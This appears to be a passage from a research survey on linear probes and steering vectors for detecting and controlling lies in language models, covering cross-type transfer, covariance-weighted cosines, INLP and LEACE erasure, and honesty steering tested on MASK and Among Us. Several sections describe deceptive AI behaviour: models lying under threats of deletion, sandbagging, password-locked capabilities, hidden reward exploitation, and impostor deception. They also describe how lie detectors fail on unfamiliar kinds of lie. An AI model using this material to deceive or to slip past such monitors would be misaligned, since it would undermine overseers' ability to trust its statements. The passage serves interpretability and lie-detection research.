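A probe trained on one kind of lie usually combines directions shared by other kinds and directions specific to its training data. If the specific part is large, the probe can fail on a new kind of lie even though a shared direction exists.

Suppose activations have three entries. Relative to honest answers, white lies shift them by (1, 3, 0) and concealed trades shift them by (1, 0, 3), so the two kinds share only the shift in the first entry. Each entry also varies randomly across answers with a standard deviation of 1. A difference-of-means probe for white lies points along (1, 3, 0). Its AUROC is 0.99 on white lies but only 0.59 on concealed trades, where the second entry adds only noise. A probe that used only the first entry would have an AUROC of 0.76 on both.

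The white-lie probe's score of 0.59 shows only that the probe gave most of its weight to the wrong entry, not that the representations are separate. To find out whether two kinds of lie share anything, researchers have to separate the shared part of each lie's representation from the part specific to its kind.

### Five types of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tried to separate the two parts using statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. For the first four types, a language model wrote true claims and then made false versions by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting a wrong detail. This gave about 1,200 statements of each type. The ethical set contains 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each followed by a verdict that the action is or isn't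 wrong. They inserted the statements and verdicts as replies from the model under study and recorded its activations.

They also built a set of sycophantic lies, in which a model drops an answer it believes in order to agree with the user. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user and the answer she believed was correct. If Llama switched to her answer, which it did on 8.5% of the questions, they labelled the new answer a lie. In the matching honest examples, the same user favoured Llama's original answer. Llama agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

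In the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because this calls for falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted the *true* statements as lies. These statements aren't lies in the usual sense, since they don't contradict what the model believes, so the set is more useful for testing whether a probe responds to literal truth or to what the user has asked for.

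Probes trained on any of the five types of truth worked well on the other four. For example, the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. This is partly because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe that transferred best among these types. The probes also worked on some of Apollo Research's tests of role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, but they scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets. In the other direction, a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored only 0.60 on definitional truth, and one trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five types.

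Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all ten sets, and it did about as well on every set as the best probe trained on a single set. The probe can't have relied on literal truth alone, because the statements labelled as lies are true in the expectation-inverted set and false in the others. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of lie doesn't find it. However, they tested the joint probe on new examples of the kinds it had trained on, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar kinds.

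Llama may also not have been lying in the sycophantic cases. A professor's opinion about her own subject is evidence, so Llama may sincerely have changed its mind. It switched more often when it was unsure of its original answer and when that answer was wrong, as a sincere reasoner would. Ying and colleagues tried keeping only questions that Llama had first answered with a probability above 0.5, and separately only those it had first answered correctly, and got similar results both ways. These filters make sincere changes of mind less likely but don't exclude them.

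### Why the ordinary cosine can mislead

The angle between two probes seems a natural measure of how much they share. But activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and two probes that differ only where the activations barely vary will give nearly the same scores. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 200 directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions. They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together:

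cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*w*<sub>A</sub>, *w*<sub>B</sub>) = *w*<sub>A</sub>ᵀΣ*w*<sub>B</sub> / √(*w*<sub>A</sub>ᵀΣ*w*<sub>A</sub> · *w*<sub>B</sub>ᵀΣ*w*<sub>B</sub>)

The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, so they look unrelated. But if the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.98. It is this high because the first entry almost entirely determines both probes' scores, and both probes give it the same weight.

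Across all pairs of training and test sets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The ordinary cosine was close to 0 for most pairs, even for definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was nearly perfect. An ordinary cosine near 0 is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two kinds of lie separately.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) replicates this result on more data, where the R² for the ordinary cosine falls as low as 0.06. It also gives a theory of when the close fit should fail, for example when lies greatly outnumber honest answers or when the comparison probe is a difference of means.

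The close fit is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe detects sycophantic lies well and a second gives highly correlated scores, the second will detect them too. Calculating the weighted cosine requires a probe already trained on the new kind of lie, so developers can use it to explain why transfer succeeded or failed, but not to predict whether a detector will catch a kind of lie for which they have no labelled examples.

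### Orthogonal directions and a universal one

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that there is no universal truth direction. They trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between these and questions on biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call nearly orthogonal. The correlation between the cosine of two probes and how well they transferred was 0.59.

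Directions with a cosine of 0.5 are far from orthogonal, since two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower values, with no pair of tasks above 0.31 in any of five models and most below 0.17. But both studies used the ordinary cosine, so their results don't rule out substantial overlap along the directions where activations vary most.

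Azizian and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on cosines. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. Replacing the linear probe with a combination of 16 small neural networks didn't help. Even the best weighted sum of the six other tasks' probes, with weights chosen using labelled answers from the seventh task, did worse than a probe trained on that task. So part of what distinguishes right from wrong answers in each task lies outside the directions found in the others. This is good evidence for a task-specific part, but it doesn't rule out a shared one.

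Their evidence from sparse probes is weaker. They added a penalty that sets many of a probe's weights to zero, and found that most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of their entries. When several entries carry the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep a few of them somewhat arbitrarily, so two probes could detect the same property from different entries.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, got a more optimistic result by training on far more kinds of data. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but 54% accurate on eight others. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested them on three types they had left out. Accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70%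 for difference of means, compared with 65% when they asked the model whether the answers were correct. In Mistral-7B, the difference-of-means probe reached 77%.

Adding more types of task generally improved accuracy, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if each dataset has its own misleading cues. More examples from one dataset repeat the same cues, while cues from many datasets tend to cancel out, leaving what the datasets have in common. When the training data also included examples from the test datasets, the accuracy of logistic regression rose to 79%, so there was also useful information specific to each dataset.

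Neither study tested lies, and their results differ partly because they used different kinds of wrong answer. Liu and colleagues mostly picked wrong options at random or had GPT models write false answers, and the tested model could often identify these as wrong. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, which it may represent as true. A direction that tracks what the model represents as true would separate right answers from wrong ones in the first case but fail in the second.

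The choice of layer may matter too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that factual truth becomes separable from negation only in the middle layers, while the direction for arithmetic keeps developing into the late layers. Comparing the two directions at a single layer could therefore make them look less alike than they are. Asking the model to assess truth also changed the directions, and probes could do no better than chance when judging a statement required counting more than two items on a list.

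### Removing directions and seeing what is left

A researcher can test for several truth directions by removing the first one and training another probe on what remains. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced this method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each activation *a* becomes

*a*′ = *a* − (*w*·*a*)*w*

For example, an activation of (3, 1) scores 3.0 along the probe direction (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting 3.0 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.6, −0.8), which scores 0 along that direction. The researcher then trains a new probe, removes its direction as well, and repeats.

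Ying and colleagues first used INLP on all their sets together and removed five general directions at right angles to each other. The first direction classified statements with an accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later ones also worked across the sets. They then used INLP again to remove directions shared by smaller groups of sets, and trained probes on each set separately using what was left. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own set but close to chance on the others.

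This shows that general and specific directions can exist in the same activations. But INLP can find more directions than there are separate signals. In the earlier example with three lies and three honest answers, lying caused a single shift of (3, 0) in the activations, and logistic regression chose the direction (1, −1). After that direction is removed, the average lie and the average honest answer still differ by (1.5, 1.5), and a second probe along (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.67. Removing the difference-of-means direction instead makes the two groups identical in one step.

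*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection along the difference of means hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Moustafa and colleagues applied INLP to their deception probes, which weakened the signal but did not eliminate it. They interpret this as meaning that the representation is partly distributed over many directions, but a single shift that INLP removes inefficiently could give the same result.

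Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is a poor way to erase a concept completely, and use LEACE for that instead. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing all linear association between activations and a label while changing the activations as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that for a yes-or-no label, such as true or false, LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes at most one direction. The true and false groups then have the same average, but their distributions can still differ in shape, so an AUROC of 0.5 isn't guaranteed in every direction.

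Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth at a time and retrained their probes. Erasing definitional truth, for instance, would leave a probe unable to separate true definitions from false ones. Probes trained on the remaining types still worked perfectly on their own type, but now transferred to some types and failed on others. Which transfers failed depended on the type erased and the type the probe was trained on.

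If all the types relied on a single direction, erasing the direction found with one type should have damaged every probe, and the probes wouldn't have transferred if each type had its own. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping groups of directions to these results, and it assigned most of the weight to directions shared by three to six kinds of data. They call this a mathematical validation of their hypothesis, which seems too strong. The fit shows that partial sharing can account for the scores, assuming that directions divide neatly into groups and that their contributions to AUROC can be summed.

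Some of the specific directions may also have nothing to do with truth. A language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues warn that this could have introduced subtle cues. A direction that tracked a cue found only in false fictional statements would look like a direction for fictional truth. It would be accurate on fictional statements, useless on the other types, and unaffected by erasing the other types' directions.

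### What post-training does to sycophantic lies

Ying and colleagues compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to be helpful assistants. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models. In the assistant versions, this fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion model and 0.59 for the 8-billion model. The probe directions for sycophancy were also less similar to those for the other types. Qwen models changed in the same way, but only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on large weights.

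They suggest that this shift may help explain why assistants flatter users more than base models do. The comparison can't establish that, because post-training changes many things at once and they didn't test whether reversing the shift would reduce sycophancy. Post-training could also teach models to take an expert's opinion more seriously, so that fewer of the switched answers contradict what the model believes in that conversation.

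Whatever the cause, the result suggests that training can change how much the representations of different lies have in common. This matters for the prediction that deception spreads from one kind of lie to others. If post-training does separate sycophantic lies from other falsehoods, further training that encourages flattery might encourage other lies less than it would have in the base model.

### Steering with general and specific directions

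Ying and colleagues also tested whether their directions influence what the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant treats as true. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities before and after steering the model at layer 15.

Steering with the specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which means the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's rose by about 5%. Steering with the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07 on average, so the ratio fell by about 7%. The effects were largest on questions where Llama already gave the correct answer a much higher probability, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Steering did very little where Llama gave the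 wrong answer the higher probability. The specific directions that raised the difference did so mostly by making wrong answers less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues call these effects modest and say that steering changed Llama's confidence but did not reliably change its answers. They also note that the test favours the specific directions, because most of them came from factual statements, while the general direction also had to fit sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The experiment is weak evidence about lying because Llama had no reason to lie about any of these questions. Other researchers have steered models on tasks where the models do lie.

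### Choosing where to look before training the probe

If the problem is that probes rely on directions specific to one kind of lie, a researcher can limit which directions a probe uses. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this with principal components in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Using Apollo Research's role-play data, they found the 100 directions along which an 8-billion-parameter Llama's activations varied most and trained probes on small subsets of those directions. They then tested the probes on insider trading and sandbagging.

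To see how well this could work, Yoo and Skapars built each subset one component at a time, always adding the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain. The probe's weights still came only from role-play. A second method used no labels from the test domain. They gave a language model the role-play passages that scored highest and lowest on each component, and had it describe the contrast and rate how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating twice.

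| Test set | All activations | Components the language model rated highest | Components chosen with test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the reason for a trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On a third set, in which the model denied insider trading when asked directly, the ordinary role-play probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement. Probes trained directly on the three test sets scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

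The components chosen for the three test sets were mostly different, so the last column of the table is weaker evidence than it seems for a small set of directions common to all these lies. No component appeared in all three lists and only five appeared in two, when random lists of the same lengths would share about four. The two insider-trading lists had no components in common, although they come from the same scenario.

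The search could also succeed partly by chance. Among 100 components, some will happen to point the same way in role-play and in sandbagging without having anything to do with deception, and the search selects them. Testing on held-out examples doesn't prevent this, because the coincidence holds for the whole dataset. Repeating the search with the honest and deceptive labels shuffled in the role-play data would be one way to check.

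The language model's choices are better evidence because it made them without labels from the test sets. Selecting components this way closed 78% of the gap on trading reports and 25% on sandbagging (deliberately failing tests). One of the useful components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and another picked up hedged, defensive wording. These descriptions fit someone hiding a trade, but the language model's output included the caveat that honest people also deny things and hedge. The components Yoo and Skapars found may represent evasiveness rather than lying, which would explain why they helped less with sandbagging.

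In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose directions by having a 3-billion-parameter Llama model play characters. It answered questions about disclosure as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components of these averages. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the ordinary assistant fell near the honest group.

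They then reduced every activation to its position along the first three components and trained probes on those three numbers. A probe with only three inputs can learn little about the wording of a particular dataset. Across five deception datasets, this improved transfer between most pairs, especially those where ordinary probes had done badly, though it sometimes reduced accuracy when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Results were broadly similar in an 8-billion-parameter model.

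Mahadik and Skapars did the same with sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man. The five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Components built from the deceptive and sycophantic characters together improved transfer for many pairs of datasets, including pairs of a deception dataset and a sycophancy dataset.

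This might mean that deception and sycophancy share a representation, but several of the sycophancy datasets measure whether a reply validates the user or avoids being direct, and a reply can do both without stating anything the model believes is false. The common factor may instead be a general willingness to put appearances ahead of candour. Some test sets were also very small. One had 22 answers, and an AUROC calculated from so few can easily be wrong by 0.1.

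The choice of characters also limits what this method can find. Al Zami and colleagues observe that all the deceptive characters in earlier published work lie by controlling what they disclose. Components built from such characters may miss other kinds of lies, such as false claims of ignorance.

### Does a direction that fits every lie represent one concept?

A probe that works on every kind of lie it was trained on is weak evidence that the model has one concept of lying. As in the earlier example of concealed trades and sandbagging, one direction can respond to several kinds of lie even if their representations share nothing. With ten kinds of lie and 8,192 dimensions, such a direction will almost always exist.

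Random variation could still make that direction a poor detector, but it often won't. In the example at the start of this section, a probe trained on white lies and concealed trades together would have an AUROC of 0.95 on each. Without the shared entry, the shifts would be (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and the joint probe would still score 0.93. The shared part barely affects the joint score, although without it a probe trained on one kind would be at chance on the other.

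Azizian and colleagues found something similar in real activations. The sum of seven separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven tasks. They argue that this confirms the directions are nearly orthogonal, because overlapping probes would have interfered with each other. But seven identical probes would also add up to a good joint probe, so this result doesn't confirm that the directions are nearly orthogonal. However, the probes mostly failed on tasks they weren't trained on, which makes it more likely that the joint probe was largely a sum of separate parts.

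Ying and colleagues consider the same explanation for their own general direction. It may be a combination of specific directions, and only those specific directions may affect what the model writes. Such a general direction would be useful for monitoring but not for steering. It would also give no reason to expect deception to spread, because strengthening one specific direction needn't strengthen the others.

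Tests on kinds of lie left out of training are more informative, because a sum of unrelated directions would succeed on a new kind only by luck. A stricter test could fit a direction to nine kinds of lie, erase it from the activations, and train a new probe on the tenth kind. If the nine share a representation with the tenth, this probe should do worse than one trained after erasing an unrelated direction along which the activations vary just as much.

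## Steering with honesty and lying vectors on tasks they were not built from

A direction can detect lies without causing them. Suppose lying raises two entries of the activations, but the later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second entry could have an AUROC of 1, even though changing that entry would not change the model's answers. Steering along a direction can reveal whether it affects the answers.

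If one direction causes every kind of lie, steering with a vector built from one kind should also change how often the model tells the others. A test of this is more convincing when its tasks differ more from the data used to build the vector.

### Building and testing a steering vector

1. Write pairs of prompts or replies that differ in honesty, and record the model's activations on each. Huan and colleagues wrote 200 pairs. One asks for a factual description of the capital of France, and its partner asks for a description that deliberately names Berlin.
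2. Turn the differences within the pairs into one vector for each layer, usually by averaging them.
3. Try several layers and strengths on examples that are not part of the final test.
4. Add the vector while the model works on a different task, and subtract it in separate runs.
5. Compare the model's statements with its beliefs, and count refusals and evasive answers separately from honest ones.
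6. Check that the model still writes coherently, answers ordinary questions correctly and follows harmless instructions. Repeat the test with random vectors of the same length.

Some researchers use the first principal component of the differences instead of their average. This can miss the lying direction, because standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which is the shift common to all pairs. Suppose lying shifts every activation by (3, 0), and the topic adds (0, 2) to half of the differences and (0, −2) to the rest. The first principal component is then (0, 1), which is the topic direction, and half of the differences score below zero along it. Huan and colleagues steered only at layers where all 200 differences scored above zero, which rules out this error.

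A vector that is too weak does nothing, and one that is too strong makes the model incoherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried every layer of Llama-3.3-70B at several strengths, looking for the setting that made the model most honest while keeping at least 90% of its normal coherence score. The best layers were about a third of the way through Llama but halfway through a Qwen model, so researchers have to repeat the search for each model.

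Comparisons with random vectors matter most when the prompt tells the model to lie. Models usually tell the truth by default, so anything that stops a model from following the instruction can look like honesty. Suppose a model is honest 20% of the time when told to lie and 95% of the time otherwise. If a random vector made it ignore the instruction in half of the cases without affecting its knowledge, its honesty would rise to 57.5%. A vector that makes the model more cautious can have a similar effect, because a model that refuses to answer tells no lies. If a test marks answers against the facts instead of the model's beliefs, a vector that corrects honest mistakes will also seem to increase honesty.

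Steering can improve results on average while making them worse on some prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. These vectors had distinct directions but worked about equally well.

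Two lying vectors can have a low cosine and still affect lying in the same way. If only the first entry of the activations affects lying, adding (1, 2, 0) or (1, 0, 2) changes the model's lying equally, although the cosine between them is 0.2. A vector's effect on other kinds of lie is better evidence of a common cause than its angle to other vectors.

### Early steering experiments, 2023–2024

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) helped make steering a general method for studying traits such as honesty. Its technique, linear artificial tomography, puts the same text into two templates, such as one asking for a truthful answer and one for a deceptive answer. It takes the difference between the two activations at the last token, then finds the first principal component of these differences over many texts.

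In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made steering more selective by training probes on individual attention heads and shifting the outputs of only the heads where the probes worked best. They used TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions both to find the steering directions and to test them, so their main result is weak evidence that the directions transfer to other tasks.

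*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether different falsehoods share a cause. It used a vector built for sycophancy to steer the model on TruthfulQA, where the user gives no opinion for the model to agree with. The vector had only a weak effect.

We would expect this if flattery and other falsehoods had mostly separate causes. But TruthfulQA is a poor test of lying, because a model that repeats a misconception may believe it. Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. On MASK, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs, they found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

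### Vectors tested close to their source

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) steered QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*. They built a vector from 400 factual statements under two system prompts, one of which threatened to delete the model if it revealed the truth. They then asked yes-or-no questions under a third prompt, which told the model that it could choose to lie or be honest. The model never lied without steering, but with the vector it lied in 40% of cases, and 8% of its responses broke the rules of the task.

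This test was very similar to the setup used to build the vector. The statements came from the same dataset, and the threatening prompt and the test prompt both said that the user could not see the conversation. The main difference was that the test prompt offered the model a choice instead of threatening it.

The model's reasoning also suggests that it was trying to follow instructions. In one example, the reasoning correctly placed Nestlé's headquarters in Switzerland, then said "maybe they want me to lie in this case" and concluded that the model had to lie. Steering may have made the model treat permission to lie as a request. In other cases, the reasoning settled on the honest answer, but the final reply was still false. Wang and colleagues regard this as deception that the reasoning conceals, but steering could also have caused an error in the reply.

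In their second experiment, the model played assistants with something to hide, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband. The researchers built the vector from the difference between a prompt that told the model to stay honest and one that allowed it to lie. Adding the vector lowered the average deception score from 0.70 to 0.59, and subtracting it raised the score to 0.83. The instruction to stay honest lowered the score to 0.53 without the vector, so adding the vector had about two-thirds of the instruction's effect. The researchers used a different vector in each experiment, so the results don't show whether lies under threat and lies in role-play share a direction.

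Huan and colleagues' vector also came from instructions. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to lie, steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. Disrupting the model would not by itself explain the fall to zero. Steering towards honesty lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, only from 61.3% to 59.7%, so it did little damage to the model's knowledge. But the vector may control how closely the model follows a request for a falsehood, which would explain both changes in honesty.

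They also tried the vector on a less similar task, in which the model played a salesperson with one of 20 personalities. In one conversation it was selling a cycling helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. When a customer with sensitive skin asked about allergies, the unsteered seller reassured the customer, while the steered seller disclosed the reactions in its first reply. The steered seller scored 7 out of 10 for honesty, compared with 4 for the unsteered seller. Across the personalities, steered sellers tended to get better sales scores than unsteered sellers who were equally honest.

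This is better evidence that the vector affects lies beyond the ones used to build it. However, the steered seller never mentioned that the helmet's fastener fails more than 30% of the time, and it named materials and alternative models that were not in its product information. The vector may have made the seller more willing to warn a customer about an allergy without making it more honest in general.

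### White lies, malicious lies and omissions

Besides their vector for white and malicious lies, Huan and colleagues built one for the contrast between lies of commission, which state something false, and lies of omission, which leave out something important. They told the model to tell each kind of lie and measured how often it did so, using 100 examples of each:

| Kind of lie | No steering | Steering towards it | Steering away from it |
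|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 44% | 9% |
| Malicious | 56% | 71% | 5% |
| Commission | 75% | 95% | 6% |
| Omission | 96% | 98% | 13% |

The vectors clearly changed what the model wrote, even though the prompt still asked for the same kind of lie. But steering away from white lies also steered towards malicious ones, so the low figures in the last column may mean that the model switched to the other kind of lie instead of telling the truth.

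A more useful test would apply the general honesty vector to all four kinds of lie and count how often the model still lies. Huan and colleagues give only single examples of this, from the burnt cake conversation. When they steered the model towards malice, it claimed that lead paint in the user's house was causing brain damage. Adding the honesty vector removed this claim but left the insults. When they steered it towards white lies and added the honesty vector, the model mentioned that the cake was a little brown but still claimed that it had turned out beautifully. The honesty vector could have less effect on white lies than on malicious ones, but one reply per condition is far too few to tell.

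### From admitting failures to MASK and a game of deception

Herbster and colleagues tested transfer on a wider range of tasks. In the April 2026 version of their study, they built an honesty vector from 90 scenarios covering several kinds of dishonesty and sycophancy, then tested it on MASK, which they had not used to build the vector or choose the layer. Steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 51.4% to between 58.0% and 65.3%, depending on the method.

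For a later revision, they built the vector from 50 scenarios in which the model is responsible for a failure and someone questions it. In one of their test conversations, the model has published a live access key in a public code repository. The gains on MASK were much larger this time, with the score rising from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Admitting a failure is quite different from writing a press statement or reporting statistics, so this is the best evidence in these studies that one vector can reduce several kinds of lie.

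They compared three methods of steering. The simplest adds the same vector at every token. The other two score each token along the honesty direction and change only those on the dishonest side of a cutoff. One moves these tokens to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other reflects them across the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 and a target of 3, both of these methods would move a token from −1 to 3 and leave a token at 3 unchanged. Adding 4 everywhere would also move the first token to 3, but it would move the second to 7.

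The revised study reports these results for Llama. The first two columns are average honesty scores out of 100 when a system prompt told the model to hide its failures:

| Method | Steering the prompt and reply | Steering the reply only | Honesty on MASK | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Same vector everywhere | 75 | 38 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Fixed target | 77 | 42 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
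| Reflection | 62 | 42 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

Steering was much less effective when it did not change the activations on the prompt. Herbster and colleagues suggest that changing those activations weakens the instruction to deceive before the model starts writing. If so, much of the effect comes from making the model less obedient. The same could be true on MASK, where the prompts also push the model to lie. A vector that makes a model ignore such pressure might do little to reduce the lies it tells without being pushed.

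Caution may also explain some of the gain. In the first version of the study, adding the same vector everywhere raised honesty from 39% to 78% on requests for disinformation, but only from 36% to 41% on questions about statistics. A model can avoid lying by refusing to write disinformation, and the published scores don't separate refusals from true statements.

The fixed-target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 16 points. Many tokens in ordinary text fall below Llama's honesty cutoff, and this method moves all of them all the way to the target. Reflection moves tokens near the cutoff only slightly, so its better MMLU score is partly due to how little it changes ordinary text. That score is weak evidence about how well the model reasons when it is about to lie and reflection pushes it much harder.

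That push could be very strong. The fixed-target method got its best results with a target 36 standard deviations above the average honest response. This is less extreme than it sounds, because Herbster and colleagues calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole responses, which vary less than individual tokens do. But with changes this large, it is important to know what a random vector of the same size would do, and they don't report testing one.

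They also steered models playing Among Us, a game in which impostors try to deceive the rest of a crew. When they steered the two impostors towards honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the fixed-target method and to 80% with reflection. They attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces ability. That claim conflicts with the large drop in MMLU score under the fixed-target method.

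The result with reflection is harder to dismiss. Steering also raised the crew's win rate in a Qwen model, where both methods left MMLU scores nearly unchanged. However, the win rate doesn't show whether an impostor confessed or became vague or hesitant. The vector also raised the MASK scores of a Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad financial advice.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

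Steering did less well when Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared it with other methods at Anthropic. They used five settings in which a Claude model was dishonest. Two were MASK and a version of the harm-pressure questions from Liars' Bench. In the other three, the researchers used models fine-tuned to be dishonest:

- **Password lock:** The model does worse at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password.
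- **Secret constraint:** The model obeys instructions written in a simple cipher but denies knowing about them.
- **Hidden goal:** The model exploits flaws in the systems that score its answers, and hides that it does so.

The researchers did not let any technique learn from labelled examples in these settings. Fine-tuning the models to respond honestly when users encouraged deception raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Steering performed worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

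*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector built from a single pair of replies. A system prompt told the model to be deceptive, and the model admitted that it intended to deceive in one reply and denied it in the other. This pair has little in common with mathematics or a question about computer security. It is more like the tasks with a secret constraint or a hidden goal, where honesty also means admitting something. On those tasks, however, a vector for confession could raise the honesty score without affecting other lies, and it might even produce false confessions.

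A vector that worked in all five settings would be good evidence of a general effect on honesty, because simpler effects would not help in every setting. For example, a vector that only made models more cautious would not help under harm pressure, where the honest answer is the one that could help a malicious user, and one that only made them readier to confess would not help them solve equations. Failure is harder to interpret. If steering made the password-locked model more honest but also damaged its mathematics, its score might not improve.

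Herbster and colleagues calculate that steering reduced dishonesty on MASK by 15% in the Anthropic comparison, compared with 60% for their own best method. They attribute much of the gap to better training data for the vector and a more careful choice of layer. Their explanation is plausible given how much their own results improved between versions, but the two teams also steered different models.

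Casademunt and colleagues tested steering on lies that no experimenter had induced. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects their developers trained them to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, though they sometimes answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and separately scored refusals, facts stated and facts contradicted, so that refusing to answer wouldn't make a model seem honest.

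They tried the vector from the single pair of replies and another from unrelated data about truthfulness. The two performed similarly, and steering with either was less reliable than giving the model examples of truthful answers, fine-tuning it on general honesty data, or having it continue plain text outside the usual chat format. The choice of layer doesn't obviously explain this, because they tried layers halfway and three-quarters of the way through each model, and halfway was the best position in Herbster and colleagues' Qwen model. But they didn't try a vector built from admissions of failure, which had transferred much better to MASK.

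## When the direction that detects lies is not the one that controls them

Some researchers have trained probes and built steering vectors on the same lies in the same model, so we can directly compare how well each direction detects lies and how well it controls them. In several of these experiments, the direction that detected lies best did little to change them. In one, the best steering vectors came from a position where a probe could detect almost nothing.

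### Instructed and spontaneous lies in one model

Josiah Luikham made the fullest comparison in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In every prompt, the system message states a fact and the user asks about it. In the instructed set, the system message also tells the model to answer honestly, to fabricate, or to leave out relevant information. In the spontaneous set, it only gives the model a reason to lie. For example, it might say that the model compiles a factory's safety logs, that a guard failure on a press injured a worker, and that reporting this would bring heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Because the prompt contains the answer, a false reply is unlikely to be an honest mistake.

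Probes transferred better from spontaneous lies to instructed ones than the other way round. At layer 35, a probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.981 on new spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones. A probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones at best, in an arrangement Luikham found that used the last token of the prompt for training and the answer for testing. The same arrangement did no better than chance at layers 20 and 25. Classifiers that identified the kind of lie did worse still. One trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

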